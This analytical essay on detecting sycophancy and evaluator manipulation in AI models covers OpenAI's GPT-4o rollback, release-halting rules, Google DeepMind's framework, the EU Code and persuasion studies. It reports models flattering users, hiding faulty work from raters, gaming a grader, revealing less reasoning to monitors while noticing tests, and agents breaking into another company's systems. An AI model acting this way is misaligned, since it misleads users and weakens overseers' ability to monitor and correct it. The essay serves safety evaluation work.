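People who favour acting on one signal usually cite the GPT-4o update. OpenAI wrote on 2 May 2025 that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also believes that the added signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

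Most of the evidence before the launch was favourable. The offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, including those of the model's behaviour. Users in the small A/B tests seemed to like the new version. The safety evaluations that could block a launch tested mainly for direct harm by malicious users, so a model that flattered ordinary users could pass them.

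The unfavourable evidence came from expert testers, who talk with each new model before launch in sessions that OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them said the model felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which they did not explicitly flag in their hands-on testing. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no deployment evaluation tracked it.

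OpenAI had to decide whether to withhold the update based on these impressions alone. It chose to launch because the users in the trial had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI tried to reduce the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

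OpenAI then promised to treat behavioural problems, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It had previously used its evaluations of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a release. It committed to blocking launches on the basis of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when measures such as A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and run a trial phase with volunteers for some updates.

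### What the case proves

The testers' unease does not meet the definition of a strong signal, because nobody had measured its size, replicated it or controlled for artefacts, and in OpenAI's account the testers did not name sycophancy. A rule that waited for one strong signal would have let the update through. The case therefore supports a low bar for investigating better than it supports acting on one strong signal. The testers' comments could have prompted a sycophancy test, which need not have taken long, since Georgetown Law points to two public datasets for the purpose and Anthropic had developed its own evaluation in 2022. Nobody has shown what the update would have scored, but users noticed the problem so quickly that a targeted test would probably have found it.

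Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times, describe a clearer warning. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them the team had found the version, known internally as HH, too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. These accounts are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement, unless staff discussed the problem informally while the official testing left it out. If the employees are right, the testers had named the problem and described how it worked, which brings their signal closer to a strong one, though they still had no measurement.

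The favourable A/B tests were also weaker evidence than they looked. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. Either a more useful model or a more flattering one would produce these results, so they gave OpenAI little reason to overrule its testers.

One famous failure cannot show how reliable testers are, though. Nathan Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, observes that models often feel odd and that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with them. OpenAI has not published how often its testers disliked a version that turned out to be fine. If that happens at most launches, blocking a launch whenever testers object would stop nearly all of them, but a few days of targeted testing each time would still be practical.

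The incident also shows a problem with defining a strong signal as a change from the previous version. OpenAI rolled back to GG, a version from late March, but Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Comparing HH with GG would have measured only the latest part of the rise in sycophancy. A fixed older model would have been a better baseline.

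### Whether OpenAI has applied its new rule

OpenAI's model reports show that it soon began measuring sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, August 2025) lists sycophancy scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main model, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, the share of sycophantic replies fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so a good offline result may partly reflect the model learning to score well with the grader. The figures from real conversations are more reassuring, though using the same grader could affect them too.

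By November 2025, OpenAI had added tests for mental health and emotional reliance to its pre-deployment safety review. Willison complained that the GPT-5.1 report gave almost no detail about what these tests contained.

The closest test of OpenAI's commitment to block launches over measured behaviour problems came in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the new version of GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI released it anyway because trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the two results disagreed. As in April 2025, OpenAI let favourable online results outweigh a warning from another source. The warning was stronger this time because it came from a measured test, but OpenAI had also looked for the specific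 problem in real use instead of relying on whether users liked the model. The safety section of OpenAI's report contains no sycophancy score.

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI began requiring models to pass alignment evaluations before employees can use them. These evaluations test for evading restrictions and deceiving users. OpenAI adopted them after its agents broke into another company's systems, not as a direct result of the sycophancy episode. In the same release, OpenAI again launched a model despite one worrying indicator. Astra's written reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models, which makes Astra harder to monitor. OpenAI was confident in releasing Astra because it did better than Sol on the alignment evaluations. But Apollo Research found that Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in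 Apollo's own tests were not substantial evidence either way.

An OpenAI update on 29 October 2026 went in the other direction, making GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the one before it on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. Its score on HealthBench, a set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. OpenAI seems to have put tone ahead of measured accuracy, which would have been surprising in early 2025, but its announcement did not compare how much the two versions flatter users.

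None of these reports describes a launch that OpenAI blocked because of a qualitative signal. This is only weak evidence that the company has ignored its rule, because OpenAI publishes system cards for models it releases and would normally not publish one for a blocked version. Outsiders can see that OpenAI tests for more behaviours than before, but not whether a tester's objection can now stop a release.

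### Dismissing and overreading a single signal

These decisions show the main weakness of the single-signal rule. When only one indicator fires, people can easily explain it away or read too much into it, depending on whether they want to release the model or stop it.

Overreading is the simpler problem to fix. Lambert estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the GPT-4o launch. If a developer runs 200 independent tests, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, at least one will give a false alarm in about 87% of releases that have nothing wrong. Requiring the result to appear again in a fresh sample, where the chance of a false alarm is also 1%, reduces this to about 2%. Replication only protects against chance results, so the developer still needs controls for artefacts.

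Dismissal is harder to prevent because some dismissals are correct. The GPT-5 report contains two examples, one better supported than the other. The main model did significantly worse than GPT-4o at refusing requests for sexually exploitative content, so OpenAI's researchers read the outputs and judged the violations to be low in severity. This addresses the signal itself, although the company was judging its own model. The model also did significantly worse on threatening hate speech, and OpenAI pointed out that another of its models had a similar score. This shows that the weakness was not new to its products, but not that it was harmless. OpenAI released GPT-5 and promised improvements in both categories.

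A developer could answer the objection by deciding in advance what would justify dismissing a strong signal. It could require a specific, tested explanation, such as a faulty grader or a misleading script, and disregard good results from other tests unless those tests could have detected the same failure. By that standard, the online trials of GPT-5.6 Sol would count against the self-harm result only if they included enough relevant conversations, which can be rare. OpenAI once estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 70 people in a trial of 100,000. A trial of that size could easily miss a serious deterioration in how a model treats these users, even if it measured the average user's experience very precisely.

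## The case for matching the response to the weight of evidence

The agreement rule and the single-signal rule both treat an alarm as something a developer either raises or doesn't. In practice, a developer can respond to a worrying result by rerunning a test, commissioning an audit, releasing the model to only a few users, or canceling the release. Supporters of a graded response argue that developers need not choose between waiting for all the indicators and acting on any one of them, because a minor step like rerunning a test requires much less evidence than a drastic one like canceling a release.

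### How much evidence a response needs

Let p be the probability that a trend is real. If the developer responds and there is no trend, it wastes a cost C. If it does nothing and the trend is real, it suffers a loss L that responding would have averted. The expected cost of responding is (1 − p) × C, and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × L. The developer should therefore respond when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C ÷ (C + L)

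Suppose L is 50. An audit that costs 1 is worthwhile when p exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. Halting a release, which costs 25, is worthwhile only when p exceeds 25/75, or about 33%. In the earlier example, one firing indicator gave a probability of 2.8% when the other three stayed silent and 44% when nobody had run the other three. Both figures justify the audit, but only the 44% justifies halting. The developer that ran fewer tests has to react more strongly to the same result, so it has good reason to run the missing ones.

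L is the net benefit of responding to a real trend, after subtracting the cost of the response. Using the net figure matters most when the response is expensive. If 50 were the gross harm, the net benefit of halting would be only 25, and the threshold would rise to 50%, so 44% would no longer be enough to justify halting.

The calculation also assumes that either response averts the whole loss. If that were true, nobody should ever halt a release, because an audit would avert the same loss at a twenty-fifth of the cost. Suppose instead that an audit finds 90% of real trends, wrongly finds one in 5% of sound models, and leads to a halt whenever it finds one. Auditing a sound model then costs 1 + 0.05 × 25 = 2.25 on average, and auditing a model with a real trend gains 0.9 × 50 − 1 = 44. The probability threshold for an audit rises to 2.25/46.25, or 4.9%, so a probability of 2.8% no longer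 justifies one.

Halting at once is better than auditing first by 6 if the trend is real and worse by 22.75 if it isn't. Halting is therefore the better choice only when the probability that the trend is real is above 22.75/28.75, or 79%. At 44%, the developer should audit before deciding. When three of the four indicators fire, the probability is 93%, and the developer should halt without waiting for an audit. This assumes that the audit can finish before the release. If the model is already in use, it may continue to mislead people during the audit.

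These numbers are invented, and L, the harm from a missed trend, is the hardest to estimate. If the loss from a needless halt is 25, the simple rule's threshold for halting is 71% when L is 10 and 5% when L is 500. The developer also has a conflict of interest, because it bears most of the loss from a needless halt, while users bear most of the harm from a missed trend. A developer that counts only its own losses will set L too low and wait too long to halt.

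### Weighing indicators instead of counting them

A k-of-n rule counts every indicator equally. The graded approach multiplies the odds by each indicator's likelihood ratio, so more reliable indicators count for more.

Suppose the approval-quality gap has a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% detection rate, while a sycophancy benchmark has rates of 20% and 60%. An alarm from the gap multiplies the odds of a real trend by 16, while one from the benchmark multiplies them by 3. Starting from 10%, the probability of a real trend rises to 47% if only the gap raises an alarm, but falls to 7% if only the benchmark does. A rule that counts alarms treats these two results the same, since each has one.

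### Google DeepMind's staged system

No developer has published a graded alarm for evaluator manipulation, but Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses stages for other risks. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, starts with early warning evaluations, which test for specific ways a model could contribute to serious harm. The company sets alert thresholds slightly below its Critical Capability Levels, so that it has warning if a model might reach one before the next full assessment. It may base these thresholds on evaluation results, expert assessments and other information. The framework does not specify how many sources must agree or how much weight each gets.

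When a model crosses an alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and what risk it poses, with help from internal and outside experts as needed. It then draws up a response plan, which usually centres on mitigations such as further safety training, monitoring, and protecting against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

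The framework also compares C with L, but without numbers. It recommends some protection for the weights of a highly manipulative model, but argues against measures that would seriously slow innovation, because the harm would develop fairly slowly and society has other defences.

According to Google DeepMind's November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, when the evidence is inconclusive about whether a model has reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL), the company designates it as "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies mitigations accordingly. The decision includes a safety margin for the limits of the company's tests and its understanding of the threat. This puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model is safe, so the company may act even when the probability that the model has reached the CCL is fairly low, although it does not publish a figure.

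Google DeepMind could not at first rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the critical level for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but further analysis showed that it had not. A rule requiring several indicators to agree would have triggered no response while the question was open.

The same doubt applies to other abilities in more recent models. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the company as saying it could not rule out that Argon, without mitigations, was approaching critical levels for cyberattacks and biological threats. The statement also covers a lower threshold for stealth and situational awareness, a model's ability to get around basic oversight and understand its own circumstances. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also assesses harmful manipulation, but the statement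 does not list manipulation among the thresholds in doubt.

For evaluator manipulation, the framework is more useful as a design than as a working alarm. Its manipulation level covers misuse against the public, not misleading raters. The stealth threshold is more relevant, because once a model reaches it, the company periodically assesses risk and may consider how the model tends to behave as well as what it can do. But the threshold depends on ability, and a model needs little stealth to learn that raters like confident answers.

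### What the EU Code of Practice requires

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most capable models can show compliance with the safety requirements of the European Union's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and the European Commission has confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

Signatories must always assess harmful manipulation, which the Code defines as the "strategic distortion" of what people believe or do, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. A few dozen paid raters don't fall into either group. The definition fits better when a company trains on feedback from millions of users, although it is unclear whether a habit reinforced by training would count as "strategic". The Code also lists deception as a possible source of loss of control over a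 model, and its definition of deception includes behaviour that evades oversight.

The Code requires signatories to gather several kinds of evidence for each risk. They collect information that isn't specific to the model, for example from research literature, incident databases and interviews with experts or affected people. They evaluate the model, and these evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. After release, they monitor the model through methods such as user feedback and anonymous reporting channels. A persuasion evaluation or sycophancy benchmark could be one of the evaluations, and deployment reports fit under monitoring. The Code does not mention the approval-quality gap.

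Signatories then estimate the probability and severity of harm. Samwald and colleagues allow a verbal score such as "moderate", or a range of probabilities paired with a range of damage in euros. The ranges are close to what the cost threshold requires.

The Code has no rule for what to do when these sources conflict, but signatories must take all of them into account. They must also add a safety margin that reflects the uncertainty of their assessments, including how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. They may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable, and they must give the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, a detailed justification for accepting it. They must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A developer with a worrying approval-quality gap and a reassuring persuasion evaluation could therefore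 decide either way, but would have to explain its decision.

The Code supports staged responses. Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests at points chosen in advance, such as a given stage of training. The results, together with monitoring and incident reports, can lead them to test more widely or to repeat the full assessment. In July 2026, the signatories' joint taskforce was still working out how these sources fit together. That month it discussed using evidence from real-world use to complement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

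### Discretion and moving thresholds

Critics of the graded approach object that it leaves too much to the developer's judgement. The 44% in the earlier example came from assuming a 70% detection rate and a 10% false alarm rate for the indicator. If managers who wanted to release the model argued for 50% and 20% instead, the probability would fall to 22%, below the simple rule's threshold for halting. Neither pair of rates is obviously wrong, and an outsider would struggle to show that the managers had chosen theirs to get the answer they wanted.

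Google DeepMind accepts that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Mowshowitz argues that such holistic judgements work in a company with a strong safety culture and fail completely in one that only wants to look safe, though he thinks the major developers' practical decisions have been reasonable so far. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research group GovAI, points out that the framework does not explain who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

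The other rules involve discretion too. Somebody has to choose the indicators and thresholds for the agreement rule and decide what counts as a strong signal for the single-signal rule. But people can make those choices before they see the results. Weights are more dangerous if the developer is still adjusting them when a release is due.

Version 3.1 of the framework allows the company to update an alert threshold after a model has crossed it, provided that the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This makes sense because a threshold that is too low will produce a false alarm with every new model. The framework also allows the company to adjust thresholds when rapid progress makes its safety buffer too small. However, the company decides whether these conditions hold, so a developer under pressure could keep raising thresholds as its models cross them.

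An earlier change shows how hard this is to judge from outside. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google DeepMind then revised its framework to focus on expected real-world harm instead of capability alone, and found that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the threshold. Yet Gemini 3 Pro did better than its predecessors on a benchmark of biology research tasks, though not on one about virology experiments. The new method may well be more accurate, since a model can answer biology questions without helping anyone build a weapon. The company kept its mitigations in place, which limits the harm if it was wrong. But readers of the report cannot tell how Deep Think would have scored under the new method, so they don't know how much of the different result came from the model and how much from the revised threshold.

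Another danger is that a developer could respond to every warning with another audit or a promise to monitor, and never stop a release. OpenAI made such a promise after GPT-5.6 Sol's poor self-harm results, although it also had favourable evidence from real use. Google DeepMind's models have met the alert threshold for cyberattacks since Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company confirmed that they had not reached the critical level and continued to apply mitigations, which is a reasonable use of staged responses.

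### Fixing the responses in advance

A developer can answer much of this criticism by writing down its responses before it has any results. For each range of probabilities, it would specify the action, who will take it and by when. It would also set each indicator's likelihood ratio, using results from past models or from models deliberately trained to manipulate raters. If an audit were still inconclusive at its deadline, the developer would move to the next response, such as a limited release.

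It should also carry unresolved evidence forward. In the earlier example, a developer that ran one indicator and saw it fire had odds of 7 to 9 that the trend was real. If the same indicator fires for the next model and the first warning is still unresolved, the odds become 49 to 9, or 84%, which is enough to justify halting at once. A developer that starts again from 10% for each release would get 44% again and order another audit. The second result adds less if the same fault in the test caused both, so the developer should check for faults before relying on the 84% figure.

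Thresholds still have to change when a developer learns more. The Code requires signatories to record how and why they have changed their safety frameworks. It would also help to test the previous model against both the old and new thresholds. For Deep Think, this would have shown whether the revised method alone was enough to remove the alert.

Fixed responses depend on the quality of the estimates behind them, which outside review can improve. Under the Code, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each risk, unless the model is similar to or safer than one already judged safe, or they search early and find nobody suitable. In the latter case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty. They must also report whether and how the outside evaluators' results influenced the decision to proceed. The evaluators have no veto, but they make it harder for a company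 to lower its estimate of p without anyone noticing.

Companies differ in how firmly they commit to external review. According to the GovAI commentary, Anthropic has promised to seek it for its risk reports under certain conditions, while Google DeepMind's framework does not specify when outside experts would take part or what information they would receive.

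## Whether the indicators measure the same thing

The calculations so far are based on the assumption that all four indicators detect the same trend. If they measure different things, a developer who waits for them to agree is waiting for several separate things to happen, and disagreement among them is less informative than the calculations imply.

### Two meanings of agreement

If two thermometers in a room both show a rise, each reading makes the other more believable, because both measure the same quantity and are unlikely to fail in the same way at the same time. Campbell and Fiske wanted this kind of agreement, or corroboration, from two methods of measuring one trait.

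Dry wood, a strong wind and a spark are separate conditions for a bad fire. A forester should worry when all three occur at once, but finding them together doesn't make any one of the observations more reliable, because dry wood is no evidence of a spark.

The four indicators resemble the forester's checks more than the thermometers. Persuasion evaluations mainly measure whether a model can change people's minds, and sycophancy benchmarks measure one form of its inclination to use manipulative means. The approval-quality gap measures how successfully it misleads its raters, and deployment reports record harm to its users. If all four are positive, the developer has found a model that is dangerous in several ways. The results confirm one another only to the extent that these properties tend to occur together, which has to be tested experimentally.

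Whether the indicators measure the same thing matters most when one of them is negative. If two indicators measure the same thing, a negative result from one is evidence against a positive result from the other, but if they measure separate conditions, a negative result is evidence against manipulation only if manipulation requires the missing condition. Evaluator manipulation requires only that the model wins approval by misleading raters. The model needs some ability to do this, but it doesn't need to be able to change a stranger's political opinion. Harm to users may follow months later or never. A developer who requires all four indicators will therefore detect a much narrower set of cases than evaluator manipulation covers, and will detect them later.

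### Four invented models

The table shows what each indicator should do for four invented models, compared with an honest and less persuasive predecessor.

| Model | Persuasion evaluation | Sycophancy benchmark | Approval-quality gap | Deployment reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuades well but is honest | fires | does not fire | does not fire | do not fire |
| Persuades poorly but flatters | does not fire | fires | fires | fire |
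| Hides faulty work from raters | does not fire | does not fire | fires | fire late, if at all |
| Does all of these except being honest | fires | fires | fires | fire |

The last three models manipulate their evaluators, but the agreement rule raises the alarm only for the fourth. A rule that acts on any one indicator catches all three but also flags the honest persuader. A rule that requires two indicators catches the flatterer but misses the model that hides faulty work, at least until users discover the faults.

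The approval-quality gap classifies all four correctly. But it needs an independent check of quality, and the flatterer might flatter mostly in conversations that have no correct answer. In that case, only the sycophancy benchmark would fire before release.

An honest persuader triggers the persuasion evaluation because the usual measure of success includes persuasion by fair means. A participant who changed their mind because of a sound argument counts the same as one who gave in to a false promise. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy.

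### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

The same study provides the best evidence that ability and inclination are separate, because it measured both in the same conversations. Its nine experiments covered public policy, finance and health, with 3,590 participants in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. Gemini 3 Pro received one of two sets of instructions: explicit steering, which required manipulative cues, or non-explicit steering, which gave it only the goal and forbade deception. The comparison group read cards instead of talking to the model.

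Each domain had four outcomes. Beliefs counted as strengthened if participants who were neutral or already leaned towards the model's side moved further that way, and as flipped if participants who began on the other side crossed the midpoint of the scale. The other two were actions: a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or asking to see an adviser, and a commitment of money from the participant's bonus.

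Manipulative cues appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering, where the model had instructions to push one side but was not asked to use manipulative cues. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and "othering and maligning", which means setting a group apart and disparaging it.

If propensity determined efficacy, explicit steering should have worked much better than non-explicit steering. In public policy, the only domain where the researchers counted cues, the two kinds of steering did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes. In finance, explicit steering strengthened beliefs more often, but the two did not differ significantly in flipping beliefs or getting participants to commit money. In health, explicit steering flipped more beliefs than non-explicit steering or the cards did, and non-explicit steering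 strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did. Finding no significant difference does not prove that the two kinds of steering work equally well.

Participants were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it disparaged a group or cast doubt on the participants' surroundings. No cue had a significant association with what participants did afterwards. These are correlations, so appeals to fear did not necessarily reduce belief change. The model may have used them when participants were already resisting.

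The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, concludes that success in one domain does not predict success in another. The difference may be partly due to the health comparison cards, which were presented as reviews from focus groups and were unusually persuasive, giving the model a stronger baseline to exceed. Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so if a developer recruited a different mix of participants each year, the indicator could change even if the model did not.

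The researchers used 5,401 human annotations to validate the automated judge that counted cues, but only on public policy conversations, so they could not compare propensity with efficacy in finance or health. They tested only text conversations in which participants faced no real harm, and King cautions that the results do not necessarily predict behaviour outside the laboratory. Because they tested only one model, the study shows that a model's success varies between domains, but not whether the models that persuade best about finance also persuade best about health.

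### Whether persuasion is one quantity

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) reports the results of running nine published persuasion tests on the same fifteen models. In one test, the model tries to persuade a simulated person to eat less meat. In another, it plays a con artist asking for donations, and in a third, it has to get another model to say a codeword without noticing. Language models played the targets in tests that needed them.

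The researchers compared how the tests ranked the models, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.25 across the eight reliable tests, while a common standard for two measures of the same thing is 0.7. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine tests. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another.

Refusals explain part of the disagreement. The researchers scored a refused attempt as zero, so a persuasive model that refused to play a con artist ranked near the bottom. Models that refused some tasks but not others lowered the agreement by about a quarter. The kind of task also seemed to matter. Tests of rational persuasion agreed moderately with one another, and most of them tracked general capability. Tests of manipulation did not agree with these or with each other, although this comparison rests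 on only eight tests.

A persuasion score reflects both a model's ability to persuade and its willingness to do so. This is a problem for an indicator of evaluator manipulation, because training a model to refuse manipulative requests could lower its score without changing how it treats raters when it answers ordinary questions, which contain no such request to refuse.

Willingness to manipulate may not be a single quantity either. Dementaviciute and colleagues describe a study by Zaman and colleagues that measured how often six models manipulated in six simulated settings. The models' rankings in different settings had an average correlation of 0.055, and Zaman and colleagues concluded that models have no stable propensity to manipulate. Six models are too few to settle this, but the result does not support treating one propensity score as a general measure.

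Human studies show a similar division between changing what people think and changing what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models talk with UK adults about real petitions. These conversations made participants more likely to sign than a comparison group, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the versions of the conversation that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. With so few points, even a correlation of 0.5 in the first experiment would fit the data. The pattern among the strategies is more informative, because giving people information about the issue was among the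 best ways to change attitudes but the worst of the eight at getting signatures.

When a persuasion score rises, a developer should therefore ask what kind of persuasion the test measured. Even a well-defined score may be too high across all models to tell them apart. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the first of four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy before and after talking with either a model or a person, without knowing which. The models moved opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, and by 4.6 points more than elite debaters who had chosen the topics and prepared for hours. In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence,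 and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

These averages cover six models from four companies. If every leading model persuades this well, a high score no longer separates safe models from unsafe ones. Suppose 95% of models that manipulate their raters would pass a given persuasiveness threshold, and so would 95% of those that don't. Passing it would then have a likelihood ratio of 1 and provide no evidence about manipulation. A large rise since the last generation could still be informative, which is one reason to define an indicator as firing when its score changes.

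But persuasiveness can also rise for an innocent reason, because a new model might simply write more. The models' advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims they make, about 37 in a typical conversation. When the researchers limited the models to human message length and speed, the number fell to about 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them.

The accuracy of the claims would be a better guide to manipulation. It varied widely between models, with some more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less accurate. Participants were poor at noticing inaccurate claims, the share of which correlated at only 0.05 with their feeling that the other party had lied or made things up.

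The best reason to expect persuasion and the approval-quality gap to rise together is that a rater who cannot check a long list of claims may approve an answer because the list is long. How often this happens is unknown, since the participants were giving their opinions on policy and were not asked to find errors, as raters often are. The indicators could still diverge over time. Five to ten months later, the models' effect on participants' opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Raters who respond at the end of a conversation do so when persuasion is near its peak, while a complaint months later may come from someone who has since changed their mind.

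### Whether sycophancy is one quantity

Rehani and colleagues found that a model with three separate factors (uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement) fitted people's ratings on the Social Sycophancy Scale significantly better than a one-factor model. But the three factors were moderately correlated, and a general factor accounted for about 70% of the variation in total scores in one sample and 61% in another. On this evidence, a total score is meaningful, although it hides some differences.

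The set-up may have made sycophancy look more unified than it is. In these samples, the researchers had instructed the chatbots to be either agreeable and flattering or challenging. People's ratings of the chatbots' behaviours will rise and fall together because such an instruction changes several behaviours at once, whereas training might change only one.

The differences matter because people respond to the three factors differently. Participants who saw more excitement in a chatbot trusted it more (correlations of 0.24 and 0.25 in the two samples), while those who saw more obsequiousness trusted it less (−0.26 and −0.34). Uncritical agreement had almost no relation to trust. Training on approval might therefore increase excitement and reduce obsequiousness. The total score could then stay the same even as the model became better at winning approval, so the sycophancy benchmark would not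 raise an alarm. But the participants were reading other people's conversations, and flattery may work better on the person who receives it.

Correlations between other sycophancy tests are weaker. Syco-bench has four parts, which test whether a model sides with the user against a friend, mirrors the user's position, favours ideas that the user claims as their own, and plays along with delusions. Syco-bench reports that the relationships between these parts are generally weak, and *PARROT* (2025), a paper on another benchmark, puts the correlations below 0.3. Either the parts measure independent kinds of sycophancy or some of them don't measure sycophancy very well, and the correlations alone cannot show which.

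Whole benchmarks can disagree too. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that SycEval ranks Gemini as the most sycophantic model, while ELEPHANT, a benchmark of how much models protect a user's self-image, ranks it as the least. But SycEval compared only three models, whose sycophancy rates ranged from 56.71% to 62.47%, so fairly small changes in the scores could have reordered them.

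The review behind this comparison better explains why benchmarks diverge. Ye and colleagues classified 70 papers by whether the model defers to the user's position or to the user as a person, and whether it does so openly or subtly. Forty-four covered open agreement with a checkable false claim, while only one covered subtle deference to a user's supposed abilities, such as lowering the standard for their work. In a survey of 106 experts, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but they disagreed about whether softened feedback and a deferential tone count. A developer who picks a popular benchmark will probably measure the kind of sycophancy that researchers find easiest to grade.

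*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) found that models represent sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise separately internally, and that researchers could strengthen or weaken either without affecting the other.

In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) further divided agreement into giving in on facts and giving in on opinions. They trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to detect one kind and tested it on the other. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In Gemma-3-12B, a probe trained on facts scored 0.98 on facts and 0.91 on opinions, so the two kinds look much alike inside the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score fell from 0.91 on facts to 0.61 on opinions. These are small models, but if the structure of sycophancy differs between models,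 it could also differ between generations. Two benchmarks that rose and fell together in older models might then stop doing so.

### What follows for the three views

The case for requiring agreement depends on the indicators measuring the same thing, and the four indicators mostly don't. A developer who wants corroboration could measure the approval-quality gap twice, with different raters and different experts checking the answers, and reasonably require the two results to agree. It would not make sense to require a persuasion evaluation to agree with them unless the developer had shown that persuasion results and the gap move together. Data from past models can help show this only if there are enough models. The standard error of a rank correlation near zero is about 0.27 with fifteen models and about 0.5 with five, so with five models even a fairly strong relationship would be hard to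 distinguish from none.

These findings support the single-signal rule, because one strong signal can be right even when the other indicators show nothing. But the developer has to decide what each signal is evidence of. A widening approval-quality gap is direct evidence of evaluator manipulation, while a strong persuasion result may be a reason to worry about misuse by propagandists, which calls for a different investigation. If any strong signal raises the same alarm, a model that persuades honestly will trigger it.

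The graded approach can accommodate different kinds of manipulation, but a single probability of "a real trend" is too crude. Suppose, as before, that the developer starts with a 10% probability of a trend, but divides it equally between flattery and hidden errors. The approval-quality gap has a 70% chance of detecting either kind. The sycophancy benchmark has a 70% chance of detecting flattery, but for hidden errors it fires only 10% of the time, the same as its false alarm rate. If the gap fires and the benchmark doesn't, the three possibilities have these weights:

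no trend: 0.90 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081

flattery: 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.0105

hidden errors: 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.0315

The probability of a trend is the last two weights divided by the sum of all three, or 34%. The simpler calculation, which assumes both indicators detect every kind of manipulation equally well, gives 21%, so disagreement is less reassuring than it implied. Agreement is also weaker evidence of a trend, because the probability when both indicators fire is 76% instead of 84%. With the costs used earlier, the developer should order an audit at each of these probabilities except 84%, which is high enough to justify halting at once. When only the gap fires, hidden errors are three times as likely as flattery, so the auditors should begin by checking the work that raters approved.

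## What happens when the indicators share their errors

When two indicators fire together, the second adds little evidence if the same fault set off both. The four-indicator example has so far assumed that this never happens. But developers build their indicators from the same few sources, mainly paid raters, AI graders, scripted tests and user complaints. A fault in any of these can set off several indicators when there is no trend, or stop several from firing when there is one.

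### Raters who are fooled twice

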